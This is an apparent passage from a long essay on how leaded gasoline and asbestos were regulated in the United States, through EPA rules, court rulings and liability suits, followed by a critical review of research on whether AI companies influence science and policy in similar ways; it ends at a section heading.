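Secrecy and control over research could keep these products on the market only because American officials were rarely willing to restrict a product on suspicion. The burden of proof fell on whoever wanted a restriction, and until 1970 no federal agency had the power to take lead out of gasoline. Congress then passed several laws that let agencies restrict hazardous products, but the laws set very different standards of proof. EPA won its case on lead under one of them and lost its case on asbestos under another.

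### A limit without a law

The 1926 committee had approved leaded gasoline provided that "proper regulations" controlled its sale and use. According to Needleman and Gee, the Public Health Service instead recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of TEL per gallon. Ethyl quickly agreed, and the government no longer felt pressure to write rules. The recommended maximum, about five grams of TEL per gallon, was more than GM's researchers had needed to stop engine knock.

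In a 1936 order, the Federal Trade Commission called Ethyl's gasoline "entirely safe" for the public and told competitors to stop disparaging it. Ten years earlier the committee had found only that a short study gave no good grounds for a ban. In 1958 Ethyl asked to raise the maximum to 4 cubic centimetres. Federal health officials agreed the next year, although their advisers regretted that nobody had done the research the committee had asked for. The committee had set no deadline for that research and no penalty for neglecting it, so the company faced no consequences for the missing evidence.

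### Two ways to regulate lead

The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict a fuel additive if its exhaust products "will endanger the public health or welfare" or will seriously impair a device that controls a car's emissions. Lawmakers had lead in mind. Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011) recounts that Harley Staggers, the bill's manager in the House, assured a colleague that the government would for the first time be able to order lead out of gasoline.

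The Act also required carmakers to cut carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel in exhaust by 90 percent within about five years. To do this, they adopted the catalytic converter, a canister in the exhaust pipe lined with a thin coating of platinum or a similar metal. As hot exhaust passes over the metal, carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Lead coats the metal and stops the reaction, so a few tankfuls of leaded gasoline can ruin a converter.

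GM therefore needed unleaded gasoline for its new cars, and its president, Edward Cole, began calling for it in 1970. The company had less to lose by doing so than in the 1920s, because it and Standard Oil had sold Ethyl to a paper company in 1962.

EPA announced in January 1971 that it was considering limits on both grounds. The two rules then moved at different speeds:

| | Protecting converters | Protecting health |
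|---|---|---|
| What EPA had to show | Lead damages the device | Lead from exhaust "will endanger" public health |
| Final rule | January 1973: stations must offer unleaded fuel | November 1973: refiners must cut total lead |
| Courts uphold it | 1974 | 1976 |

Engineers could settle the question about converters with a bench test. The health rule took longer because EPA first tried to work out how much lead in the air was dangerous. It proposed limits in February 1972, took comments for 120 days and held hearings in three cities. It then concluded that nobody could identify a dangerous level, since people also take in lead from food and paint. In January 1973 it proposed the limits again, this time because gasoline added significantly to people's total lead exposure. It took comments for another 60 days and gave refiners an extra year to comply. EPA made its final decision only after the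 Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued and a court ordered the agency to decide within 30 days.

### The meaning of "will endanger"

Refiners and makers of lead additives, including Ethyl and DuPont, sued. In December 1974 a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court in Washington voided the health rule by two votes to one. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule in March 1976 by five votes to four.

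According to the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), the companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that EPA had to prove harm from gasoline lead alone. Hardly any evidence could have met that test, because lead from food, paint and exhaust mixes in a child's blood and a doctor cannot tell which source did the damage. The companies accepted that exhaust supplied about 90 percent of the lead in the air but disputed how much of it got into people.

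Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that to endanger someone is to threaten harm, whether or not the harm ever happens. A town in the path of a hurricane is in danger even if the storm misses it. He noted that a neighbouring section of the Act applied only to pollutants with "an adverse effect" on health, so Congress could have required actual harm here too. The House had also voted to make EPA base any limit on "specific findings" from the scientific evidence, but Congress dropped that requirement from the final law.

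Ethyl argued as a fallback that harm must at least be probable. The majority rejected this too, because it thought danger depended on both the severity and the likelihood of harm, so a smaller chance of a graver harm could justify a limit. It cited a case in which another appeals court had ordered a mining company to stop, within a reasonable time, dumping asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, which supplied several towns' drinking water. That order was based on an unproved theory that swallowing the fibres caused cancer. Wright thought the evidence on lead was considerably firmer.

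This standard was precautionary, but the majority still reviewed the medical evidence and asked whether EPA had a rational basis for its conclusion. One more vote for the companies would have voided the rule.

The lawsuit also delayed the cuts, because EPA held off enforcing them while the case went on and then wrote a new schedule. When gasoline ran short in 1979, EPA gave refiners another year. They had to reach the final average of half a gram of lead per gallon in October 1980, almost ten years after EPA's first announcement.

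### The blood survey and the retreat of 1982

Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1983 that Americans' average blood lead fell by 37 percent between 1976 and 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 µg/dL. They used blood samples from a national health survey that covered nearly all ages. Over the same period, the amount of lead that refiners put into gasoline fell by about half. Blood lead and gasoline lead also moved together over shorter periods, and both rose in summer, when people drove more.

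The industry's scientists objected that the survey teams had moved from place to place, so the apparent decline in blood lead might reflect differences between towns rather than a change over time. They also suggested that food had come to contain less lead. A panel of outside statisticians reviewed the data for EPA and accepted that the decline was real. The panel thought the data were consistent with gasoline being an important cause, but noted that a correlation could not prove it.

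An experiment in Italy had come closer to proof. In the late 1970s, researchers arranged for refiners around Turin to use lead from an Australian mine, which has an unusual mix of isotopes (atoms of the same element with different weights). By tracing that mix in people's blood, they found that gasoline supplied about a quarter of the lead in the blood of adults in the city. This estimate probably understated gasoline's contribution, because it left out lead from earlier gasoline that remained in soil and in people's bones.

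While scientists were analysing the American survey, the Reagan administration was trying to loosen the limits. A task force under Vice President George Bush put the lead rule on its list of burdensome regulations in 1981, and in February 1982 EPA proposed to relax or abolish it. The agency's head, Anne Gorsuch, had already met representatives of a small New Mexico refiner, who came away believing she would not enforce the rule against them. This looked like regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

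Doctors, environmental groups and newspapers attacked the proposal, and the survey results gave them a measurement that was hard to dismiss. In October 1982 EPA reversed itself and tightened the rule. The old limit was an average over all gasoline, including unleaded. As more drivers bought unleaded for their new cars, refiners could put more lead into each gallon of leaded fuel and still meet the limit. EPA therefore set a new limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. When small refiners sued, the appeals court in Washington largely upheld the rule and said the evidence would have justified a complete ban.

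### The analysis of 1985

By 1984 EPA's economists were working out what it would cost to remove nearly all the remaining lead. Joel Schwartz and four colleagues published the final version, *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*, in February 1985. They compared the existing limit of 1.1 grams with a new limit of 0.1 grams. These are their estimates for 1986:

| Effect of the lower limit in 1986 | Millions of 1983 dollars |
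|---|---|
| Children's medical care and special schooling | 600 |
| Adults' high blood pressure, heart attacks and strokes | 5,897 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Less car maintenance | 914 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits | 7,821 |
| Extra refining costs | 608 |
| Net benefit | 7,213 |

The economists estimated that the lower limit would keep about 172,000 children below a blood lead level of 25 µg/dL, at which doctors were then supposed to intervene. They allowed roughly $900 per child for medical care and $2,600 for extra teaching, or about $600 million in total. That figure was almost certainly too low, because it left out lost earnings and any harm to children whose blood lead stayed below 25.

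Many drivers put leaded gasoline in cars with catalytic converters because it was cheaper, and the lead ruined the converters. Cutting the lead to almost nothing would reduce pollution because this practice would then do much less damage to converters.

The largest estimated benefit, from lower blood pressure in adults, was the least certain because the research linking blood pressure to lead was new. Without it, the benefits were still $1.9 billion, three times the cost. Lead salts and the chemicals that refiners added to flush them out fouled spark plugs and corroded exhaust pipes, and motorists paid for the repairs. The savings on maintenance alone exceeded the extra cost of refining, which was roughly half a cent per gallon of gasoline sold, so a sceptic who rejected all the medical evidence could still have supported the cut.

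In March 1985 the EPA ordered refiners to cut lead to half a gram per gallon of leaded gasoline by July and a tenth of a gram by January 1986. In 1990 Congress banned the remaining leaded gasoline, effective at the end of 1995.

### Exports and bribes

Makers of TEL could still sell it abroad. The most important was Octel, a British company that renamed itself Innospec in 2006 and became the last large producer of TEL for cars. As rich countries stopped buying, the company depended on governments elsewhere that had not yet switched to unleaded gasoline.

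In March 2010 Innospec pleaded guilty in Washington, and its British subsidiary did so in London. The company admitted paying kickbacks to Saddam Hussein's government to win TEL contracts under the United Nations' oil-for-food programme, and later bribing Iraqi oil officials. It paid some of the later bribes to make sure that a competing fuel additive failed a field test. In Indonesia the company's agents bribed officials to keep the country buying TEL while it was planning to switch to unleaded gasoline. Indonesia finished the switch in 2006, several years later than planned. The company agreed to pay about $40 million to American and British authorities. British courts later convicted four former executives, including two chief executives.

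The Indonesian case is unusually direct evidence of a company paying to delay a phase-out. But the bribes may explain only part of the delay, because prosecutors did not need to show how long the bribes had prolonged it, and Indonesia also had to pay for new refinery equipment.

### Lawsuits against the asbestos makers

Regulators moved slowly on asbestos too. In 1972 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decided to lower its workplace limit from five fibres per cubic centimetre of air to two, but gave employers until 1976 to comply. In 1983 it issued a six-month emergency limit of 0.5 fibres, which it estimated would eventually prevent 80 deaths. A federal appeals court struck down the emergency limit the next year because it found the estimate too uncertain. OSHA lowered the limit to 0.2 fibres in 1986 and 0.1 in 1994.

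Lawsuits by injured workers hurt the manufacturers more. American compensation laws generally stop employees from suing their own employer, so Clarence Borel, who worked as an insulator in Texas from 1936 to 1969, sued the companies whose insulation he had handled. He died of mesothelioma before the trial. In September 1973, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, upheld the jury's verdict of about $79,000 for his widow in *Borel v. Fibreboard*.

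The judges held that the manufacturers owed a warning to the men who would breathe the dust, even though they had sold their insulation to contractors. Nobody could tell whose fibres had made Borel ill, so the judges let the jury hold each company liable for the whole injury if its product had contributed to it. Ethyl later tried to defeat the lead rule by pointing out that people also absorbed lead from several sources.

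Tens of thousands of workers sued after Borel. From 1977 their lawyers could also show juries the 1935 letters between Sumner Simpson and Vandiver Brown, and some juries began to award punitive damages. By August 1982 Johns-Manville faced about 16,500 lawsuits, and its consultants expected the eventual bill to reach about $2 billion. The company was still solvent, with a net worth of about $1.1 billion, but it filed for bankruptcy on 26 August, which froze the suits.

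The asbestos manufacturer Manville came out of bankruptcy in 1988 after handing most of its shares to a trust for the victims. The trust ran short of money within two years, and from 1995 it paid only a tenth of the value of each claim. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a policy institute, estimated in 2005 that about 730,000 people had made asbestos claims by the end of 2002, at a total cost of $70 billion. The injured received about 42 cents of each dollar spent, and most of the rest went to lawyers and other litigation costs.

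Sales collapsed during the same years. These are US Geological Survey estimates of the asbestos Americans used, rounded for the middle years:

| Year | Tons used | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1973 | 803,000 | *Borel* decision |
| 1979 | 560,000 | EPA announces that it may restrict asbestos |
| 1982 | 250,000 | Johns-Manville files for bankruptcy |
| 1989 | 55,000 | EPA bans most uses |
| 1991 | 35,000 | Court overturns most of the ban |
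| 2025 | 50 | 2024 ban in force |

American asbestos use had already fallen by 93 percent when EPA issued its first general ban. The lawsuits were probably the main cause, though not the only one, because manufacturers now had to expect claims for decades after each sale and insurers became unwilling to cover them. Much of the fall between 1979 and 1982 coincided with a deep slump in building. Plastic pipe was also replacing asbestos-cement pipe, and EPA had banned most sprayed-on asbestos insulation in 1973.

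### Why the ban of 1989 failed

EPA based its asbestos ban on the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Rothschild (2023) explains in *Unreasonable Risk* that this law made companies submit new chemicals for review but let tens of thousands of existing ones stay on sale without safety tests. To restrict an existing chemical, EPA had to show that it posed an "unreasonable risk" after considering the economic consequences. Officials chose asbestos as their test case because its dangers were so well known.

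The Environmental Protection Agency announced plans to ban asbestos in 1979, reviewed more than a hundred studies and issued the ban in July 1989. It covered nearly all asbestos products and was to take effect in three stages. Manufacturers sued at once, and the Fifth Circuit unanimously overturned most of the ban in October 1991. The same court had earlier opened the way for workers' asbestos lawsuits in *Borel*.

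In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit did not dispute that asbestos was dangerous, but it ruled against EPA's ban mainly because the law required the "least burdensome" rule that would protect people adequately. A ban was the most burdensome option the law listed, so EPA had to show that every lighter one, including warning labels and tighter workplace controls, would be inadequate. EPA had compared a complete ban only with leaving things as they were. It had not estimated how many lives intermediate measures would save, because it believed that no exposure was safe. The judges replied that Congress had not asked for zero risk.

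They also criticized the agency's calculations. EPA estimated that the ban would cost $450 million to $800 million and save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, which counts future benefits for less than present ones. Using the discounted figure, the ban would cost $3 million to $5.4 million per life saved, which was within the range that American agencies then accepted. But that cost varied greatly between products. Banning asbestos pipe would save about three lives for $128 million to $227 million, or at least $43 million each.

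The long latency of asbestos disease made the benefits of regulation harder to calculate. EPA had counted benefits over only thirteen years, to 2000, and treated any lives saved later as an unquantified benefit. The judges objected that a twenty-year-old starting work would still be at risk more than thirty years after the calculation stopped, and they did not let EPA use the uncounted lives to justify the high costs. They also said that EPA should discount benefits from the date of injury rather than the date of exposure. Counting over a longer period would have helped EPA's case, but discounting from the injury would have hurt it, because at 3 percent a year, a death prevented thirty years from now counts as about 0.4 of a death prevented today.

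The agency made other mistakes. It revealed one of its main methods for estimating exposure only after the hearings had closed. It also refused to weigh the dangers of substitutes, some of which were known to cause cancer, and banned some products for which no substitute yet existed.

For years, environmental groups and many EPA officials blamed the law's cost test. They argued that if ten years of work and a 45,000-page record could not justify a ban on asbestos, EPA could not ban any existing chemical under that test. Rothschild used EPA's archives to dispute this. She thinks the agency could have justified the ban on costs and benefits if it had quantified all the harms it had information about. She attributes much of the trouble to the White House budget office, which wanted OSHA to deal with asbestos and fought EPA over its analysis.

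The 1985 lead rule partly supports her view, because EPA had counted the rule's benefits carefully and they far exceeded the costs. But a more careful analysis of the asbestos ban's costs and benefits would not have met the demand to examine every less restrictive measure for every product. Judges also applied different tests under the two laws. In *Ethyl*, they asked whether EPA had a rational basis for finding a significant risk. For the asbestos ban, Congress required "substantial evidence", a stricter test.

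According to Environmental Law Reporter (1992), EPA went back to the court to ask whether the first stage of the ban, on products such as asbestos clothing, roofing felt and floor tile, still stood. The judges had let the agency keep the ban on products that nobody still made. In 1993 EPA listed what was still banned: flooring felt, four kinds of paper and board, and any new use of asbestos. It did not try to ban another existing chemical under that part of the law until Congress amended it.

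### The new law and the ban of 2024

Congress rewrote the law in 2016. By then, Rothschild reports, states had passed more than 1,100 chemical laws of their own, and manufacturers wanted one national set of rules to replace them. Democrats agreed to limit the states' powers in exchange for barring EPA from considering cost when it decides whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk. Congress also removed the words "least burdensome" from the law, according to *EPA To Reconsider Asbestos Part 1 Risk Management Rule Following Legal Challenge*, by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell (2025).

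EPA used its new powers to regulate chrysotile asbestos in March 2024. By then only eight American plants still used raw asbestos. They made chlorine by passing an electric current through salt water, and used an asbestos sheet to keep the products apart. The rule would have had little chance of passing the old test, given the figures in EPA's *Asbestos Part 1; Chrysotile Asbestos; Regulation of Certain Conditions of Use* (2024). Converting the plants would take about $3 billion of investment. EPA expected most of that investment to happen eventually without a rule, and estimated that the rule would cost the chlorine industry up to an extra $43 million a year. It valued preventing the cancers it could count at about $6,000 a year, because so few people were still exposed. It also expected millions of dollars a year in benefits from lower electricity use.

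The agency banned imports of raw asbestos from May 2024 and gave the plants years to convert. Under the eCFR's *Manufacturing, processing, distribution in commerce and commercial use of chrysotile asbestos diaphragms* (2026), most plants must stop using asbestos by May 2029. A company converting several plants may keep using it at up to two of them until 2032 and at one until 2036. A nuclear site in South Carolina may use asbestos gaskets until the end of 2037.

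Industry groups sued because they thought the rule was too strict, while unions and health groups sued because they thought it was too weak. In June 2025 EPA, now under the Trump administration, told the court that it planned to reconsider the ban. Chemical Processing's *EPA Seeks Delay to Potentially Overturn Chrysotile Asbestos Ban* (2025) reported that the reconsideration would take about 30 months and would include whether permanent workplace protections would be enough. But a year later the agency was defending the rule in court, according to Borst's *EPA defends Biden-era asbestos ban in court* (2026).

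On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed every challenge to EPA's asbestos ban because none of the groups had shown that the rule injured it or its members. The ban stands, but the judges did not decide whether EPA had acted lawfully (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA’s Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing*, 2026). Two months earlier, a different panel of the same court had struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, holding that the agency had misread how the 2016 law lets it determine risk. *TSCA Upheaval* (National Law Review, 2026) compares that ruling's possible effect on other chemicals to the effect of the 1991 decision. A future administration could still weaken the asbestos ban by writing a new rule.

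### Which causes mattered most

The catalytic converter probably did the most to end leaded gasoline in the United States. Once new cars needed unleaded fuel, sales of leaded gasoline would shrink as owners scrapped their old cars, regardless of concern about children's health. The converter rule also got through the courts two years before the health rule, although EPA had announced both on the same day. West Germany limited lead to 0.15 grams per litre in 1976, long before most of its cars had converters, so a government could cut lead sharply without the carmakers' help. But leaded gasoline stayed on sale there until converters had spread.

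Independent measurement did more to speed up the decline in sales than to start it. Patterson's and Needleman's work and the blood survey explain why EPA tightened the limits on lead in gasoline in 1982 and 1985 instead of waiting for old cars to disappear. The evidence for this is good because the agency changed course within months in 1982, though political embarrassment over Gorsuch's meeting also played a part. Measurement had a slower effect on asbestos, though Selikoff's findings helped Borel's lawyers prove their case.

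The importance of the precautionary reading of "will endanger" is harder to judge. Without it, EPA would have had to prove actual harm from exhaust in the mid-1970s, before Needleman had published his study of milk teeth. The health rule would probably have come several years later, but unleaded gasoline would have spread anyway.

Lawsuits did little against leaded gasoline. A child who had lost a few IQ points had no diagnosis to present in court, whereas a diagnosis of mesothelioma is almost enough on its own to show that asbestos was the cause. Liability was probably decisive for asbestos in the United States, since most of the decline in use came before the ban, and use kept falling after the court overturned it. The effect of the companies' letters is uncertain. Borel won his case before lawyers found the letters, but they made later verdicts larger and less predictable, which may have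 pushed Johns-Manville into bankruptcy sooner.

European governments ended asbestos sales by law, without lawsuits on the scale that had ended them in the United States. France banned asbestos from January 1997, a few months after its medical research institute estimated that it was killing about 2,000 people a year. Canada, then a major exporter, complained to the World Trade Organization that France should have allowed "controlled use" instead. Canada lost in 2001, partly because the judges doubted that builders and repair workers could control the dust. Britain banned chrysotile in 1999, and the rest of the European Union had to follow by 2005. Many of the countries that still buy asbestos have neither a ban nor courts in which a sick worker could realistically sue the mine that supplied it.

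## The case that AI companies influence research and policy in the same ways

Several researchers argue that AI companies now influence science and government much as the makers of leaded gasoline and asbestos did. In their account, the companies pay for research on their own products, decide which outsiders may study them, and help write the rules. These researchers usually compare AI with tobacco, because lawsuits in the 1990s exposed the cigarette makers' files, but Ethyl and Johns-Manville had used many of the same methods earlier.

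The best-known comparison between AI and asbestos concerns the product rather than its makers. In an item about AI in health care, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard institute that studies the internet, quotes the law professor Jonathan Zittrain as saying that he thinks of machine learning "kind of as asbestos". He said that it turns out to be everywhere although nobody chose to install it, and that people may regret its hidden effects only once it is too hard to remove. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2020), Zittrain later repeated the comparison for medical AI that is "done wrong", and pointed out how easily image software makes mistakes. MIT students had made Google's software identify a cat as guacamole by changing a few pixels. The writer Cory Doctorow makes the same comparison in Pluralistic's *Code is a liability (not an asset)* (2026), but for the huge amount of code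 that AI produces.

Zittrain and Doctorow could be right even if AI companies published everything they knew. To show that the companies behave like Ethyl or Johns-Manville, critics need evidence about money, access and publication.

### Company money in university research

The argument about companies' conduct largely began with *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021). Abdalla and Abdalla asked readers to imagine a leading health conference where tobacco companies had funded the event and many of the speakers. They then checked whether computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies.

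Of the 49 professors who had published at least one recent paper on the ethics of AI, 19 had received company money, 14 had not, and 16 gave too little information to tell. The two researchers report that 58 percent of those with known funding had received company money, but the share of all 49 could be anywhere from 39 to 71 percent, depending on the missing 16. When the researchers also counted student fellowships, internships and past jobs, 32 of 33 professors had some tie to a company. This count treats an internship fifteen years ago the same as a current grant, so it is weak evidence of pressure on a professor's present work.

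Their figures for other AI professors weaken the suggestion that companies seek out ethicists in particular. The companies were paying for AI research in general. Of the 83 professors whose funding they could establish, 48 (58 percent) had received company money, the same rate as among those who wrote about ethics.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors learn which questions attract grants, so money can shift a field without anyone planning it. They do not claim that the companies intended to distort anything, and they point out that historians can prove the tobacco companies' intentions only because lawsuits made internal papers public. They admit that the tobacco analogy is imperfect and that they chose it partly because readers react badly to tobacco money.

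Four elite universities do not represent the whole field. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) checked the acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences to see who funded them. The share acknowledging company funding rose from under 2 percent in 2015 to just over 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022. Governments and charities funded 51 percent of the papers published between 2018 and 2022.

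The company share is a minimum, because some authors forget to acknowledge their funders and a paper by Google's own staff may list no funder. The sample also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not cover it. Even so, these figures are far from the near-monopoly that Kehoe's laboratory had on the science of lead.

Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12 percent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of unfunded ones. The comparison is misleading because the threshold differed between groups. It was at least 570 citations for company-funded papers but 893 for papers with public or charitable funding. The median citation counts are a fairer comparison, at 86 for company-funded papers, 44 for those with other funding and 10 for unfunded ones. Some of that lead comes from tools such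 as PyTorch, Meta's programming library, which researchers cite because they use it, regardless of their opinion of Meta.

The paper's full title also describes company-funded research as more insular, but the data are less clear. Company-funded papers cite one another more often than other papers cite them, by about 2 percentage points, though publicly funded and unfunded papers show an even stronger preference for citing their own group.

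### What the companies choose to study

Kehoe looked for visible poisoning in adults and so missed the harm to children's intelligence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) asked whether AI companies have a similar blind spot. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text and images, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They used an OpenAI model to help pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

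They conclude that the companies mostly study models before release and neglect what happens once people use them. Only 4 percent of the companies' papers on generative AI dealt with high-risk uses and harms such as medical advice, misinformation and persuasion. The universities did little better, at 6 percent. The gap varies by subject:

| Subject | Company papers per 1,000 | University papers per 1,000 |
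|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5 | 15 |
| Medicine | 6 | 15 |
| Finance | 6 | 10 |
| Persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| False statements and coding errors | 16 | 8 |

The rates in the table are calculated from Strauss and colleagues' paper counts, which divide each paper among its authors' institutions. The companies published relatively little on misinformation and medicine, as the critics would predict. But they published proportionally twice as much as the universities on their models' tendency to make things up, a subject that embarrasses the companies and that customers complain about. Hardly anyone studied persuasion. The team found no papers on addiction to chatbots or emotional relationships with them, although lawsuits already blamed such relationships for self-harm among teenagers.

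The counts come from a search for particular words in titles and abstracts, so they would miss a paper that described flattery in other terms. They are also small, and six company papers on persuasion are too few to support a firm conclusion about anyone's motives.

Strauss and colleagues attribute the pattern partly to commercial incentives and partly to a common belief among AI safety researchers that the gravest danger is a catastrophe caused by the model itself. The second explanation has no parallel in the history of lead or asbestos. The companies also devote 16 percent of their generative AI papers to safety, compared with 12 percent at the universities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities.

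### Undisclosed ties in research on social media

Scientists have studied company influence on social media research more closely, and some of the same firms now build frontier AI. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. They searched public records for authors who had worked for Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, received money from those companies, or written papers with their employees. They counted only ties from the three to five years that each journal's rules cover.

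They found such ties for 49 percent of the articles, but only 20 percent gave readers any sign of one. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42 percent had a tie that the authors should arguably have mentioned.

The team found such ties for only 21 percent of the 1,210 social media researchers, and a tenth of the researchers accounted for 79 percent of all the years of company support. But those with ties published often in these journals and also judged other scientists' work. Of the 80 academic editors the team identified, 34 percent had ties, and none of the published articles mentioned them. Emery Hayhurst, Ethyl's undisclosed consultant, was in the same position in 1925.

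The team also estimates that about 80 percent of the articles had a company tie through an author, an editor or a reviewer. This estimate is less certain because it assumes that anonymous reviewers resemble the 82 who let the journals print their names. The definition of a tie is also broad. A joint paper with a Microsoft employee counts even if the article is about the platform X. But public records are very incomplete, showing only 14 percent of the years of company funding that the editors listed on their own CVs.

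Articles about why people share false news had more company ties than average, and articles about how the platforms work had fewer. Companies that wanted to blame users rather than their own designs might produce this pattern by choosing whom to fund. It could also arise because scientists who study platform design find the companies unhelpful. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether money changed anyone's interests or went to people who already had them. They did not compare the findings of scientists with and without company ties on the same question. They disclose ties of their own, including Microsoft's support for the research centre that two of them belong to.

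The same four scientists had set out the possible methods of influence in an earlier essay, *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025). They name the asbestos makers' concealment as a precedent and expect much the same from technology companies. They stress that a company can bias the evidence without faking anything. For example, researchers usually accept an effect as real if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time, but Meta's staff relaxed the limit to 10 percent when they studied whether the company's platform improved well-being.

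Meta later worked with university scientists on a study of the 2020 American election. People who stopped using the platform cast 2.6 percent fewer votes for Donald Trump, and the probability of such a result by chance was 1.5 percent. But the team had tested many outcomes, and correcting for that raised the figure to 7.6 percent, so they reported no significant effect. Under the looser rule that Meta had used for benefits, the result would have counted as significant. The correction was good practice, since anyone who tests enough outcomes will find some effects by chance. The problem is that Meta used a looser rule for benefits, though two studies cannot show whether it did so because the findings were favorable.

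Meta's conduct during the election study is more troubling. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that the company took 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the research, and that the study's scientists did not disclose them when they first published. The critics compare Meta's measures to fitting filters on a factory's chimneys only while somebody measures the smoke. Alice Hamilton had made a similar objection to the Bureau of Mines' use of well-ventilated cages in its tests of leaded gasoline.

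The closest parallel to Johns-Manville also comes from Meta. Four employees gave Congress documents that they said showed the company deleting evidence of harm to children who used its virtual-reality headsets. They also said its lawyers had advised researchers not to collect such evidence. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. These cases make it reasonable to worry about companies that hold similar data on chatbots, but they are not evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic has suppressed a finding.

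### Influence on governments

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) extend the argument from science to regulation in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They list 27 ways a company can gain influence over the rules, from lobbying and political donations to hiring former officials and sponsoring research. They then looked for these in 100 news articles. A discussion group of researchers had gathered 25 as relevant examples, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025.

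The researchers found 249 instances in all, and 64 of the 75 Reuters reports contained at least one. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles they had gathered but in 3 percent of the Reuters reports, so the gathered articles mainly show which stories had caught the critics' attention.

Two people labelled each article separately before discussing it. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44 and none of the same ones for 35. That is a lot of disagreement for a method that depends on judgement, although they settled on final labels together. The list of mechanisms is also very broad. It includes exaggerated claims about technology and complaints about unfair rules, and it counts a private meeting with an official whether or not the official changed his mind. Apart from attempts to shape public debate, the most common entries concerned companies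 that ignored or stretched the law on subjects such as copyright, privacy and competition, which may be serious offences but are quite unlike hiding a hazard.

Birhane and colleagues call their study "primarily descriptive" and say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs, yet they conclude that policymakers should treat it as an emergency. A count of news stories cannot support that conclusion. Showing capture requires a decision that came out differently because of the company, as when Ethyl won the right to approve a government report. The better evidence they cite is of this kind. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against lobbying, obtained documents on the European Union's AI law and concluded that years of pressure from technology companies had weakened the law's safety obligations.

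National interest was the third most common argument against regulation in the news articles. Its proponents say that a country that restrains its AI companies will fall behind its rivals in wealth and military strength. The argument resembles Midgley's claim in 1925 that nothing else could do what tetraethyl lead did for engines. Ethyl's spokesman also appealed to the national interest when he said the additive would save petroleum. In both cases, speakers treat a restriction as the loss of the whole benefit, so they hardly discuss milder rules or safer versions.

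Midgley's claim was about chemistry, and his own papers proved it false. The claim about national necessity is a forecast of what rival governments and companies will do, so nobody can test it by experiment. It also has more substance than Midgley's, because China has strong AI companies that would keep going if another country stopped alone. But that supports a much narrower conclusion than its supporters often draw. If a rule delayed each new model by a month for safety tests, the importance of that delay would depend on how far ahead the country was. In 1925 no official asked how much alcohol or benzene refiners could supply. The equivalent question now is how much delay or expense a particular AI rule would cause.

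Governments may also believe in the AI race without being persuaded by the companies. Officials wanted strong armies and growing economies long before AI existed, just as navies wanted asbestos to protect their ships from fire. Agreement between a government and a company does not by itself show which persuaded the other.

### Whether anyone holds Kehoe's position

Kehoe claimed to be the only source of new information about lead. No company or scientist could claim that about AI as a whole, but on some questions AI companies are close to being the only source.

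AI companies have the most control over data on how people use their products. According to Strauss and colleagues, only the companies can see users' conversations, reports of safety failures, the data used to adjust a model and the results of internal tests. An outsider studying whether a chatbot makes lonely people lonelier can recruit volunteers and question them, but the company could look at millions of conversations. Anthropic publishes some findings of this kind from Clio, a tool that analyses conversations while protecting users' privacy. At the time of the study, Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app but not business customers.

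Computing power gives the companies another advantage. Universities cannot afford to train models as large as the leading ones, so the companies run most of the experiments on how dangerous behaviour develops during full-scale training. Academics who need large computers often rent them from the same firms or accept them as gifts.

The companies also control what their employees publish. Abdalla and Abdalla cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" and to consult its policy and public relations staff on certain subjects. Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's research on the ethics of AI, lost her job in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Google fired her for refusing to retract it, but Google said she had resigned. She and her co-authors published the paper a few months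 later, and it became one of the best-known criticisms of these models. LeRoy Gardner's findings of tumours in mice, by contrast, went unpublished for decades.

A company can also withhold research for reasons unrelated to safety, and the public still loses access to the findings. Strauss and colleagues found that both companies and universities published less on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite a press report that DeepMind might be withholding papers to keep them from competitors.

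Anyone outside the company can at least question a released model and publish the answers, and many academic groups do. But if the model is closed, the company keeps the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine how the model behaves) on its own computers. Outsiders can then see what the model does but cannot examine its internal workings, and the company may change or withdraw it before anyone repeats the experiment.

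### Who pays the outside evaluators
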